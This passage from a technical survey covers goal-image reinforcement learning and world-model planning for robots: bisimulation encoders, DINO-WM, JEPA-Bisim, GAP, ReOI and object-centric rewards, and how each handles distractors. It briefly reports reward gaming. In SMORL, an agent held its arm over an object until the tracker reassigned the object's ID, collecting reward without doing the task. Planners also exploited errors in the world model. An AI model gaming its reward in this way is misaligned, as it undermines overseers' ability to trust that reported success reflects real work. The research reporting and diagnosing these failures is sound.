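But the on-policy metric treats too many tasks as analogous. Pressing a button two steps away and closing a drawer two steps away earn the same rewards, so the distance between them is 0. An encoder that matched the metric exactly would record only the number of steps left, which doesn't tell a policy what to do. Hyeon and colleagues found the same problem with representations that record only the distance to the goal. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues list this dependence on the number of steps as a limitation. Their policy still solved tasks using φ, so the trained encoder probably kept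 more information than the exact metric requires.

### When the whole image has to match

Wallpaper has no effect on these distances only if it has no effect on the reward. Suppose the robot is two steps from putting the mug on the tray, and one goal image shows the second mug where it is now while another shows it at the far edge of the table. If the reward depends only on the first mug, the distance between the two tasks is 0. If the reward requires the whole image to match, and moving the second mug takes two more steps, the tasks take two and four steps, and the distance between them is 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.54. The metric now depends on the second mug because the reward does, so an encoder that matches the metric has to represent that mug.

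A television picture that never reappears is worse because, as with dual representations, it makes an exact match impossible, so the reward stays at −1 forever. The distance between a task with such a goal image and the two-step task is 0.81 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1. If every goal image includes such a picture, the distance between any two tasks is 0, and the metric can't distinguish a nearly finished task from one that has just begun.

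The formal definition of GCB gives a reward of 1 if the next state equals the goal and 0 otherwise, but the experiments use a different reward. In the drawer task, the simulator checks whether the drawer handle is within 0.05 units of its target position, so the reward ignores the other objects in the scene. A real robot with only a goal image would need another way to get this information, such as a detector that finds the drawer.

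Even if the reward ignored the second mug for some goals, ψ would still represent the mug if other goals concerned it. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues prove that, if any state can be a goal, the learned embeddings keep enough information to learn any task whose reward depends only on the state. Moving the second mug is one such task, so the embeddings have to record its position.

### Drawers, buttons and analogies

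Hansen-Estruch and colleagues describe their subject as "the use of analogies rather than robustness to distractors", although some of their tests include distractors. In one environment, a simulated robot arm had to move a drawer to a given position. In the other, it had to either do that or press a button that opens or closes another drawer. Each scene contained up to four irrelevant objects, drawn from 84 shapes, and in some tests a natural video played in the background. Each method learned from the same 50,000 steps, recorded by a scripted policy that reached its goal in about 80% of attempts.

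The table shows success rates averaged over five training runs. It compares GCB with a variational autoencoder, the kind of network used in RIG, and with the best alternative on each test, which may be the autoencoder itself.

| Test | GCB | Autoencoder | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 53.3% | 46.3% | 48.3% |
| Drawer, video background | 44.8% | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| Button and drawer | 44.0% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
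| Button and drawer, video background | 32.2% | 11.5% | 25.5% |
| Analogy | 40.3% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Analogy, video background | 30.3% | 11.2% | 14.5% |

The video reduced GCB's success rate by 9 to 12 percentage points in the first two environments, and the autoencoder's by 20 and 41. GCB was therefore less affected by an exogenous distractor, although the autoencoder did better on the button and drawer task without video.

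The first four tests are weak evidence about irrelevant objects, because the goal image came from a scene with the same objects in the same starting positions. The analogy test is more informative because the policy received a pair of images from another scene, which usually had different irrelevant objects and a drawer of a different colour in a different position. GCB's success was only about four points lower than with the true goal image, while the autoencoder's was 24 points lower. The test changed the objects, colours and positions together, so it doesn't show how much the irrelevant objects mattered. It also didn't require the policy to ignore an object that had moved between the scene and its own goal image.

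### Harder distractors

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more demanding test of exogenous distractors. It modifies six simulated control tasks by changing the colours of objects, moving the camera and playing videos in the background. The changes either stay fixed during an attempt or vary continuously. The camera and colours vary by up to 10% of the maximum range in the easy version, which has four videos, and by up to 20% in the medium version, which has eight.

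The table gives average scores out of 1,000 for SAC and QT-Opt, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Both trained on randomly cropped images, which was essential for good results.

| Distractions | SAC | QT-Opt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 836 | 820 |
| Easy, fixed | 182 | 317 |
| Easy, changing | 270 | 343 |
| Medium, fixed | 113 | 165 |
| Medium, changing | 89 | 103 |

The agents trained with the distractions present, so unfamiliar scenes don't explain these scores. In the medium version with changing distractions, the agents barely did better than one whose camera faced away from the task. Combining distractions also lowered scores more than their separate effects would suggest. In the easy version with fixed distractions, QT-Opt kept 88% of its score with only the camera changes, 92% with only the colour changes and 60% with only the videos. If the effects were independent, it would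 have kept about 48% with all three, but it kept 39%.

Stone and colleagues did not test a bisimulation method, so their results show how hard the problem was in 2021 but not whether bisimulation solves it. They also define distractions as things the agent can't affect, which excludes a second mug that the agent could move.

### How much the metric contributes

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* tested five methods that learn such metrics, along with SAC and DeepMDP, in 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC consistently did worst. SAC and DeepMDP, which have no metric loss, did well with both image and numerical observations. For these two, greyscale video backgrounds were not much harder than plain ones. Zhang and colleagues, like most later researchers on these metrics, had used greyscale videos, so success in that setting is weaker evidence of robustness than it first appeared.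 Coloured videos were harder when the test videos differed from the training ones, and random noise in every background pixel was the hardest setting.

Layer normalisation, which rescales each embedding to a standard range, was an important detail. The table shows averages of the study's scores (out of 1,000) on six tasks with numerical observations. DBC-normed is a version of DBC that limits the size of the embedding, and SimSR is a later method that compares embeddings by the angle between them.

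| Method | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

With normalisation, DeepMDP matched the best metric method. SimSR gained nothing from added normalisation, perhaps because it already normalises its embeddings. SimSR also trains its encoder to predict its own next embedding, as DeepMDP does, and the study found that SimSR's success depended on this.

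Scores don't show directly whether an encoder ignores distractors, so the study also measured a *denoising factor*. Let P be the average distance between embeddings of the same state with different noise, and N the average distance between embeddings of randomly chosen observations. The factor is (N − P) / (N + P), which equals 1 for an encoder that ignores noise completely. If P is 1 and N is 3, the factor is 0.5.

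To isolate the metric's effect, the study trained one encoder with only the metric loss while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. This encoder filtered out some noise, but less than one trained to predict its own next embedding. Adding a metric loss to that prediction loss generally didn't help. This is evidence against the extra loss more than against bisimulation itself, because an embedding that predicts both the reward and its own future already meets the conditions for bisimulation.

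Practical methods cause part of the problem because they only approximate the metric. For example, they use rewards recorded under older versions of the policy and rely on a learned prediction model. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) found that DBC's embedding can capture noise that is correlated over time, and attributes this to the prediction model. A television programme is noise of this kind, because each frame resembles the last.

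The study's tasks mostly involve moving a simulated body, with noise that the agent can't affect and no goal images. They don't include objects that the robot could move but the reward ignores, where bisimulation has the clearest advantage in theory. Bisimulation is still in use, and *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains a bisimulation encoder within a world model for planning.

### Collapse when rewards are rare

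Goal-reaching rewards are usually sparse, meaning they are the same at almost every step. This is a problem for a metric that starts from differences in reward. If 2% of recorded steps have a different reward from the rest, two randomly chosen steps have different rewards only 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 4% of the time. For all other pairs, the reward term is zero, and an embedding that has collapsed to a constant makes the other two terms zero as well, so the loss is zero.

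*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) explains why this happens in practice. In principle, two states that differ only in distant rewards should still have different embeddings. But the encoder trains while the agent is still exploring, and if the agent hasn't found any rewards, all of its experience looks alike. The encoder then merges states it should keep apart, and the policy receives the merged embeddings. GCB's tests avoided the worst of this problem because the recordings came from a policy that usually reached its goal.

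The opposite failure, in which the embeddings grow without limit, is also possible because the target distance depends on the encoder's own embeddings. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong propose three remedies:

- limiting the size of the embedding, since true distances can't exceed a known bound (10 if rewards differ by at most 1 and γ = 0.9);
- adding a reward for reaching situations that the prediction model gets wrong, which encourages exploration and gives the metric some differences to work with;
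- training an inverse model on the embeddings, as Ivashkov and colleagues later did to prevent collapse.

They report that the resulting method copes better with sparse rewards and solves tasks with distractors on which earlier methods fail. Of the three remedies, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* tested only the limit on size, in DBC-normed. Without layer normalisation, the limit more than doubled DBC's average score in the six tasks, from 226 to 520, which was still well below SimSR's 776.

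The other two remedies could bring distractors back. A television that the model can't predict produces large errors, so the exploration reward might draw the agent towards it and make the metric sensitive to it. An inverse model, as in AC-State, encourages the encoder to record the second mug, which it could have ignored under the task's reward alone.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the difference in rewards with a difference in predicted rewards. It proves that the average distance between states in the region without rewards is then greater than zero, so an embedding that matches the exact metric can't collapse all of those states to one point. The theorem doesn't ensure that the distances reflect the mug rather than the television.

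## Planning towards a goal image with a learned model

An agent can also pursue a goal image without training a policy or a reward for that goal. It learns a world model from recordings of its actions, predicts the results of many possible action sequences, and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal image. Distractors can distort both the predictions and the measured distance to the goal.

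Many planners search with the cross-entropy method. They draw a large number of random action sequences, score each one with the model, keep the best few and draw new sequences close to those. After several rounds, the robot carries out some or all of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

### Predicting only the difference

A standard world model learns to predict everything in the next image. If a robot has to pick up a pen from a cluttered desk, this objective gives the clutter as much weight as the pen. Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020), in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, trained a model to predict only the difference between the goal image and the future image. Their method, GAP, has three networks:

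- an encoder that turns the current image s_t and the goal image s_g into one vector, z_t;
- a decoder that rebuilds the difference s_g − s_t from z_t;
- a dynamics network that predicts z_{t+1} from z_t and the action.

The training data came from a simulated arm that moved at random for 2,000 episodes of 50 steps. Each training example was a 30-step stretch of an episode with its last frame as the goal.

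To plan, GAP gives the encoder the goal image twice, which produces z_g, the embedding of a finished task, where the difference between scene and goal is zero. The planner then searches for the 15 actions that minimise ‖z_g − z‖², the squared distance between z_g and the predicted embedding z, summed over the predicted steps.

### Which prediction errors matter

Nair and colleagues based GAP on a theorem about planning with an imperfect model. Suppose the planner chooses between several action sequences. Sequence i would really end at a distance c_i from the goal, and the model predicts ĉ_i. Sequence 1 is truly the best, but the planner picks whichever has the lowest prediction. Its choice is guaranteed to be within ε of the best if

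|ĉ₁ − c₁| < ε

and, for every sequence that is worse than the best by more than ε,

|ĉ_i − c_i| < (c_i − c₁) − ε

For example, suppose the true distances are 2, 5 and 12, and ε = 1. If the first prediction is off by less than 1, it stays below 3. If the second is off by less than 2 and the third by less than 9, both stay above 3, and the planner picks the first sequence. The model can therefore be much less accurate about bad plans than about good ones.

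They checked this in a simple navigation task with 100 candidate sequences, adding noise to the predictions for one group of ten at a time. Success dropped sharply when the noise affected the better sequences, but noise on the worst ones made almost no difference unless it was very large.

The theorem takes the goal distance as given, even if it also counts a second mug in the wrong place.

GAP relates to the theorem because the difference between the current image and the goal image shrinks as the robot approaches the goal. Smaller differences are easier to predict, so the model should be most accurate for plans that nearly succeed.

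### What cancels and what doesn't

The subtraction removes anything that looks the same in both images. If the second mug stands in the same place in both, its pixels cancel, so the model doesn't have to represent it.

A bowl that appears only in the goal image doesn't cancel, because GAP compares embeddings and part of the goal embedding encodes the bowl. With a squared pixel distance, the bowl would add the same amount to every plan's distance, as a steady change in lighting does, and leave the ranking intact. The network also trains on few examples with objects that appear only in the goal, because its training goals are the last frames of the same recordings. A second mug that has moved since the goal photograph was taken doesn't cancel either.

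Even when the second mug cancels out of the comparison with the goal image, the planner may knock it aside. In one example, Nair and colleagues compared predictions for an action sequence that hit blocks other than the target. A standard model predicted that these blocks would move, but GAP didn't model the contact. The researchers present this as evidence that GAP ignores irrelevant objects, but it also means that the planner can't avoid such collisions.

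They expected GAP to be less suitable for scenes with changing light or moving distractors, because these remain in the difference between the scene and the goal image, so the model still learns to predict them. They thought that solving this would probably require a person to indicate which kinds of variation matter to the goal.

### How well GAP worked

The tests used 64-by-64-pixel images of a simulated arm and a table with three blocks. The four tasks were to push one block to a position, push two blocks, close a door and open a door. The door tasks had irrelevant objects on the table. Over 200 trials per task, GAP did better than a standard world model, a model with an encoder trained to predict actions, and RIG. On three of the four tasks, its success rate was 10 to 20 percentage points higher.

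GAP's errors were also distributed as intended. Over 1,000 random action sequences, it had the highest average prediction error of all the models but by far the lowest error on the ten that ended closest to the goal.

Two variants help to explain this. One predicted the difference from the first image instead of the goal. It had larger errors than full GAP on the best sequences, although it was competitive on the door tasks. The other received the goal image but predicted whole images. It did as well as full GAP on video from real robots, where the researchers measured only prediction error, so the benefit there came from giving the model the goal, and the subtraction added nothing measurable. The descriptions of the four simulated tasks mention no moving distractors and no clutter that differs between the scene and the goal image.

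### DINO-WM and the sum over patches

GAP learns its own encoder from the robot's recordings. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an existing one, DINOv2, a later version of the DINO encoder that divides an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Zhou and colleagues argue that seeing is a general skill that benefits from internet-scale data, so relearning it in every new environment is inefficient.

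DINO-WM keeps the image encoder, DINOv2, frozen and trains a second network to predict the patch vectors of the next image from those of recent images and the robot's actions. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. Because training never changes the encoder, it can't collapse to producing the same vectors for every image. The recordings used for training don't have to contain rewards or expert demonstrations.

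The planner encodes the goal image as z_g and minimises

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

where ẑ_T is the predicted set of patch vectors at the end of the plan. Zhou and colleagues tested this in six simulated environments, including mazes, a rope and a T-shaped block that the agent pushes. On their hardest tasks, they report an average improvement of 45% over earlier work.

The cost C gives every patch the same weight. Suppose an image has 196 patches, and the mug covers four patches where it stands and another four where it should be. If each of these eight differs from the goal image by a squared distance of 50, the misplaced mug adds 400 to C. If evening light changes each of the other 188 patches by a squared distance of 3, the background adds 564.

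If the model predicted the background perfectly, the 564 would again not change the ranking of plans. But suppose the model's errors for one plan make each background patch look closer to the goal by 1. That lowers the plan's cost by 188, almost half the reduction from putting the mug in the right place.

A second mug that is in a different place in the goal image also covers eight patches and adds another 400 to the cost. Moving that mug to its place in the goal image lowers the cost as much as doing the task. The patches that show the robot's arm also count toward the cost.

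### Slow features

Researchers often discuss the background problem in terms of "slow features", meaning anything in an image that changes slowly or not at all. The argument comes from *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal, SV, Jalagam and colleagues, 2022). A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, trains an encoder together with a network that predicts the next embedding, without rebuilding images. To prevent collapse, one version adds a penalty if a number in the embedding varies too little across a batch of recordings, and another if two numbers carry the same information.

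Sobal and colleagues found a useless encoder that minimizes this loss. Suppose the background is random noise that stays fixed during each recording but differs between recordings. An encoder could copy a few background pixels. These values don't change during a recording, so predicting no change gives zero prediction error. They vary between recordings and are independent of each other, so both penalties are also zero. The total loss is then zero, but the embedding contains nothing about what the agent is doing.

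TCN avoided a similar trap by taking its negative frames from the same video as the anchor.

Sobal and colleagues had an agent move a dot across a square, then used a linear layer to read the dot's position from the embedding. When the background changed at every frame, the JEPA methods did at least as well as a method that reconstructed the images. When the background stayed fixed within each recording, the JEPA methods failed, even though the researchers tuned the settings separately for each kind and level of noise. Adding a second, motionless dot caused a similar drop. The researchers warned that a model trained on dash-cam video might similarly concentrate on the clouds instead of the traffic. An encoder trained to predict actions did very well in all these tests, but it captured only the dot that the agent controlled.

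Levy (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argues that the features a JEPA keeps depend on how well they predict themselves as a set, not just on how easy each one is to predict. A traffic light is hard to predict, but the encoder may keep its colour because it helps to predict whether the cars will stop. Levy's controlled experiments show that unpredictable features can become better represented when they help to predict others. By the same reasoning, an encoder might keep an unpredictable television if its glow helps to predict the brightness of the table.

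DINO-WM can't fail in the way Sobal and colleagues describe, because its encoder isn't trained on the recordings. But DINOv2's features include the background, which therefore affects both the predictions and the cost.

### Adding a bisimulation encoder

*JEPA-Bisim* tries to remove the background from DINOv2's features. It adds a small network that compresses each patch's features from 384 numbers to 32, and trains it together with the prediction network. Planning works as in DINO-WM, but with the compressed vectors.

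The new network has a bisimulation loss without the reward term. For two recorded states with compressed embeddings w and w′, and actions a and a′, the loss is

(‖w − w′‖ − γ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖)²

where T is the prediction network. Two states should be close together if the states that follow them are close together.

The paper tests the method on PointMaze, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, and on PushT, the task with the T-shaped block. Each condition has 50 episodes. The table shows success rates calculated from the paper's figures for success in the familiar scene and the percentage lost in each altered one. The third column gives results for a DINO-WM trained on data in which 40% of the recordings had altered backgrounds.

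| Test scene | PointMaze, DINO-WM | PointMaze, DINO-WM with varied backgrounds | PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim | PushT, DINO-WM | PushT, JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 82% | 78% | 48% | 36% |
| Slight colour change | 72% | 82% | 80% | 38% | 36% |
| Colour gradient | 60% | 82% | 76% | 38% | 36% |
| Large colour change | 56% | 68% | 86% | 14% | 32% |
| Large colour gradient | 48% | 64% | 78% | 24% | 32% |
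| Moving dots | 78% | 82% | 82% | 12% | 30% |

On PointMaze, the large colour gradient reduced DINO-WM's success rate by 40% but did not reduce *JEPA-Bisim*'s. The difference of 15 episodes out of 50 is too large to be chance. Training on varied backgrounds helped with mild changes but less with the strongest ones, which were stronger than any in training.

On PushT, *JEPA-Bisim* had a smaller advantage in absolute success than in relative loss. Both models trained on only 1,000 samples. In the altered scenes, DINO-WM's success rate fell by an average of 47.6% relative to its original level, and *JEPA-Bisim*'s fell by 7.8%. But *JEPA-Bisim* started from a lower level, so its average success rate in the altered scenes was about 33%, compared with 25% for DINO-WM. With the two mildest changes, DINO-WM was still ahead by one episode.

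The paper doesn't state whether the goal image had the same altered background as the scene. If it did, the tests show whether the predictions stay accurate against an unfamiliar background. If the goal image kept the original background, the tests also show whether the goal distance ignores a mismatch between the goal image and the scene, as when a goal photographed in the morning is used in the evening. The altered backgrounds and moving dots are exogenous, since the dots never touch the ball. PushT also requires the pusher to reach its position in the goal image, so the agent's body is part of the goal, as it was in RIG's tests.

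### What the metric means without rewards

The paper argues that the reward term isn't essential, and that leaving it out keeps the model independent of any one task. Without it, only the term of the on-policy metric that compares the next states is left:

d(z, z′) = γ W(P, P′)

A distance of zero between all states solves this equation, as it does when an agent has found no rewards. It is the only bounded solution. If D is the largest distance between any two states, the Wasserstein distance W can't exceed D, because it is an average of such distances, so no distance can exceed γD. With γ = 0.9, D would be at most 0.9D, which is possible only if D is zero.

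This undermines the paper's theorem. Let J(z) be the total planning cost over T steps from a state z, and let H be an upper limit on the size of the embeddings. The theorem is

|J(z) − J(z′)| ≤ 8HT · d(z, z′)

The bound is meant to show that two scenes which differ only in wallpaper have a small d and therefore lead to similar plans. But if d is zero for every pair, the bound gives a ball beside the goal the same planning cost as a ball at the far end of the maze. The theorem also assumes that the embedding's distances match d to within some error, and its proof assumes that this error is no larger than d. When d is zero for every pair, only a collapsed encoder, which maps every scene to the same embedding, satisfies both assumptions.

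The trained encoder avoids collapse because a variance regulariser forces its embeddings to vary in every direction except the one in which they vary most. That direction is exempt because, in DINOv2's features, it mostly reflects the background. DINOv2's embeddings of the same three states in front of three backgrounds separated by background along this direction.

The robustness in the table is real, but the metric can't explain it. The altered backgrounds appear only at test time, so the bisimulation loss never compares one state in front of two backgrounds. The compression, the exemption and the loss itself could each have contributed, and the reported comparisons don't include a version that drops only the loss.

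Without the reward, the metric also loses its theoretical ability to ignore the second mug. The regulariser only requires that the embeddings vary, and a second mug that moves around in the training recordings can provide that variation just as well as the first can.

### Plans that work only in the model

Planning can go wrong even in a familiar scene, because a long search tends to find actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the released DINO-WM on a task called Wall, in which the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. They carried out the planner's current plan after every round of the search. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

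GAP's theorem helps to explain this. It requires that the model not rate any bad plan as much better than it is. The planner scores 300 plans in each of 30 rounds, 9,000 in total, and one bad plan rated far too highly can be enough to mislead it.

Tian and colleagues corrected this with a small network that estimates actions from the predicted states. DINO-WM predicts one state for every five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same state, so the network estimates only their sum. The planner then penalises sequences whose actions don't add up to the estimate. This raised success on Wall to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time across the tests.

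The problem varies a lot between tasks. On PointMaze and PushT, DINO-WM's final plans solved every problem that an earlier round had solved. On Wall, some of the position labels in the training data didn't match the images, and the failed plans exploited these errors. None of the tasks had added distractors.

### Removing unfamiliar objects before predicting

Unfamiliar objects can cause the same kind of false success. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, trained DINO-WM on 500 recordings of a real arm in a toy kitchen, where the task was to move a green pepper from a cutting board to a pan. They then added objects that the recordings didn't contain, such as a parcel, a kettle and a pressure cooker. These objects warped or vanished in the predicted images. In one case, the model predicted success for a grasp that failed, and in another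 the pepper disappeared.

Their method, ReOI, edits the camera image before the model uses it:

1. The world model predicts the result of a familiar test movement.
2. GPT-4o, a model that takes both images and text, compares the first and fifth predicted frames and lists the objects that have disappeared or distorted.
3. An image editor removes those objects from the current camera image and fills in the gaps.
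4. The world model predicts the result of each candidate plan from the edited image.
5. The program pastes the removed objects back into the predicted images at the right depth.

The last step matters because an irrelevant object can still be in the way. GPT-4o then examines the completed images and rejects plans in which the arm hits something.

In ten trials with unfamiliar objects, the robot had seven successes and one collision with ReOI, compared with two successes and four collisions with plain DINO-WM. A more cautious method that rejected any prediction too far from the training data also had one collision, but it never completed the task. To check whether unfamiliar objects also spoil predictions of familiar ones, Chen and colleagues removed the unfamiliar objects from both the predicted and the real images before comparing the two. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity was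 0.63 with plain DINO-WM and 0.79 with ReOI.

ReOI removes objects that are unfamiliar to the model, whether or not they are relevant to the task. It would leave a second pepper in the image, because peppers are familiar to the model, but would remove an unfamiliar target. Chen and colleagues also limited the method to objects that stand still.

The robot received its task as a sentence, so the experiment didn't test editing with a goal image. If the goal image also contained the parcel, someone would have to edit it out of that image too. Otherwise the planner would treat the parcel as missing from the scene.

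### Separating the agent's motion from the rest

A model can learn which changes come from the agent, rather than relying on an edited image. Shi, Guo and colleagues did this in *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026), using MiniGrid, a simple grid world where an agent walks to a goal while a blue ball moves at random. For each map, they made 16 recordings by combining four agent paths with four ball paths. They trained one part of the embedding to stay the same when only the ball's path changes, and another to stay the same when only the agent's path changes. They also trained each part to predict the position and movement of what it represents.

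The separation worked. Changing the ball's path moved the original embedding about half as far as changing the agent's path did, but it moved the part meant for the agent only 13% as far.

Separating the embedding into parts did little for planning by distance. Using the cross-entropy method and the distance to the goal's embedding, planning succeeded 13.6% of the time with the original embedding, 14.7% with the separated parts, and 19.2% with the parts used as corrections to the original embedding. Shi and colleagues then used a planner that extracts the positions of the agent, the goal and the walls from the embedding and searches for a route. It succeeded 78.8% of the time with the original embedding and 82.4% with the corrections, and the results varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs. Most of the improvement came from planning with explicit positions, which requires position labels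 during training.

The training method combines every ball path with every agent path, so it assumes that the ball moves independently of the agent. The second mug does not meet this assumption because the arm can knock it.

### Learning the goal distance

Another option is to keep the world model and change how it compares images. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, studied a ball that has to reach a goal in another room. When the ball is just across the wall from the goal, the image looks similar to the goal image, but the ball still has to go round through a doorway. The sum over patches therefore often favours the wrong side of the wall. They found this when planning with DINOv2 and with I-JEPA, another frozen image encoder.

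They trained a small network, called an adapter, that transforms each patch vector before the comparison. The world model and the image encoder stay unchanged. At first, the ball starts close to the goal, where the plain distance already works well. When it reaches the goal, the later images in that attempt should have a smaller distance than the earlier ones. If e is an earlier image and l a later one, the loss is

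max(0, m + c(l) − c(e))

where c is the distance after the adapter and m is a margin. For example, with m = 1, distances of 5 for the earlier image and 4.5 for the later one give a loss of 0.5. Failed attempts add some comparisons too, based on how close they came to successful routes. The starting positions then move further away, and the improved distance guides the next round of attempts.

Over 50 test cases with goals that the adapter hadn't trained on, the planner's success rate rose from 54% to 98% in the two rooms and from 82% to 96% in a U-shaped maze. When the ball started in the opposite room, the planner succeeded in 24 of 25 cases, up from 6. In layouts where the wall and doorway had moved, the new distance ordered pairs of positions correctly 85.8% of the time, up from 71.9%.

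The method needs a signal that an attempt has succeeded and a way to start the agent near the goal. Covering all the starting positions took 6,121 attempts in the two-room environment, where the ball's state is just two numbers. Mylonas and Spyropoulos warn that the number of attempts needed could grow rapidly in more complex tasks.

The experiments didn't include distractors. Training shouldn't lead the adapter to keep information about a lamp that switches on and off at random. But if a television programme always starts when the attempt does, the adapter might learn to treat changes in the programme as progress.

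The second mug is harder to exclude because the adapter applies the same network to every patch, and patches that show similar mugs probably have similar vectors. An adapter that lets the first mug affect the distance would then tend to let the second one affect it too, even if the success signal does not depend on the second mug.

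## Entity-centric reinforcement learning: matching objects instead of images

DINO-WM's goal distance sums differences over image patches without grouping the patches by object. Entity-centric methods instead turn the current image and the goal image into sets of vectors, ideally with one vector per object, and compare the sets object by object. Each object then has its own distance to its goal, so an agent could act on one mug's distance and ignore another's. This requires each vector to describe exactly one object, and the agent needs a way to determine which objects matter.

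### From an image to a set of objects

A common way to find objects without labels is slot attention, which dates from 2020. An image network first turns the picture into many feature vectors, one per region. Slot attention gathers these into a much smaller, fixed number of vectors called slots. Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, describe the procedure, which has these steps:

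1. Give each slot a random starting vector.
2. Score how well each region's features match each slot.
3. Divide each region among the slots according to the scores, so that its shares add up to 1.
4. Replace each slot with the sum of the features, weighted by its shares.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times.

For example, suppose a region of a red cube scores 2 with one slot and 0 with another. The shares are proportional to e² and e⁰, so the first slot gets 88% of the region and the second gets 12%. In ordinary attention, the shares add up to 1 for each slot instead of each region, so both slots could attend mostly to the red cube. In slot attention, the more of a region one slot gets, the less is left for the others, which pushes the slots towards different parts of the image.

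A decoder then rebuilds the picture, or its features, from the slots alone, and training reduces the reconstruction error. To follow objects through a video, the SAVi model starts each frame with slots predicted from the previous frame, so a slot tends to stay with its object. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) tested this version on robot tasks in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*

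*Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (Haramati, Daniel and Tamar, 2024) uses deep latent particles instead. This is a variational autoencoder like RIG's, but it describes an image with a set of particles. Each particle has a position, a width and height, a depth, a transparency and a short vector for its appearance. The decoder draws each particle as a small patch, pastes it at the particle's position, and adds a background drawn from one separate particle.

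A particle tends to stay on one object because it describes only a small region and can store little information. Haramati and colleagues used 24 particles, more than enough for their scenes, with only four numbers each for appearance, and report that this kept two cubes from sharing a particle. Still, according to *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026), a particle may not correspond to an object, and one object may take up several particles. The particles also have no fixed order, so the red cube might be particle 3 in the scene and particle 17 in the goal image. *EC-Diffuser* (2024) needs a specially designed network because nothing links the particles across time steps or camera views.

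Haramati and colleagues gave the background particle a single number for appearance and discarded that particle after training, which keeps a constant background out of what the agent learns. One number couldn't capture a television's changing picture, so other particles would probably describe it.

### SMORL: one object at a time

*Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) introduced SMORL, which uses goals for single objects. Its image model, SCALOR, learns from video recorded while a robot arm moves at random. For each object it finds, SCALOR produces a *what* vector for appearance and a *where* vector for position and size.

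To set a goal for a practice attempt, SMORL picks one object from the first image, keeps its *what* vector and draws a new *where* vector at random. It then finds the object in each current image whose *what* vector is closest to the goal's. The reward is the negative distance between that object's *where* vector and the goal's. If no object is similar enough, the agent gets a fixed penalty.

Zadaianchuk and colleagues first tried to identify the object through SCALOR's own tracking, which gives each object an identity number and carries it from frame to frame. The agent learned to hold its arm exactly over the object until the tracker transferred the object's number to the arm, then move the arm to the goal position. This raised the reward without moving the object. Matching by appearance prevented this, but it relies on the objects looking different.

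At test time, SCALOR turns the user's goal image into a list of objects, and the agent works through them one by one, returning to any that are still out of place. This assumes that the goals for different objects don't interfere with each other.

When Zadaianchuk and colleagues supplied the true positions instead of images, a standard method (SAC with relabelled goals) did about as well as SMORL with two pucks. With three or four, it failed to rearrange any of them, while SMORL still could. In tests using images of one and two pucks, SMORL did about as well as the best alternative when the pucks started in fixed places, and much better than RIG and its successor Skew-Fit when they started in random ones. It still did much worse than SAC with the true positions, and the researchers suspect that SCALOR handles hidden objects badly.

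SMORL's list includes the second mug, so if that mug has moved since the photograph, the agent will spend time putting it back. But a person can easily delete the second mug's entry so that the goal concerns only the first. This isn't possible when a single vector represents the whole image.

### Comparing whole sets

SMORL's goals can interfere with each other. For example, if two cubes have to go into a corridor only one cube wide, the one at the back has to go in first. Haramati and colleagues therefore give the policy every particle from the scene and the goal image at once, through a network they call the Entity Interaction Transformer:

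1. Self-attention lets each scene particle draw on the other scene particles, so the network can represent one cube blocking another.
2. Cross-attention lets each scene particle draw on the goal particles.
3. A further round of self-attention combines the results.
4. A final attention step reduces the set to one vector, from which a small network chooses the action.

The network doesn't need an explicit list of which scene particle belongs to which goal particle. It also accepts particles from several cameras, and adding a second camera made learning much faster.

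The reward does need pairs. Haramati and colleagues based it on the Chamfer distance, which pairs each item in one set with its nearest counterpart in the other, in both directions, and averages the distances. The standard version uses the same distance for finding the counterpart and for measuring how far away it is. Theirs finds the counterpart by appearance and measures by position:

D = mean over scene objects x of ‖p(x) − p(m(x))‖₁ + mean over goal objects y of ‖p(y) − p(m(y))‖₁

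Here p is an object's position, m maps each object to its most similar-looking counterpart in the other image, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the horizontal and vertical differences. If several objects share a counterpart, their distances are averaged first. The reward is −D, averaged over the cameras. An object without a similar enough counterpart incurs a fixed penalty, because otherwise the agent could raise its reward by pushing a cube off the table or hiding it.

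The robot's arm also produces particles, and including them in the comparison with the goal would reward the agent for matching the arm's position, as VIP's reward did. Haramati and colleagues spent five minutes marking the relevant particles in 20 images, then trained a small classifier to keep the cubes' particles and drop the rest. The classifier affects only the reward, so the policy still receives all the foreground particles.

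### A stray can in the goal image

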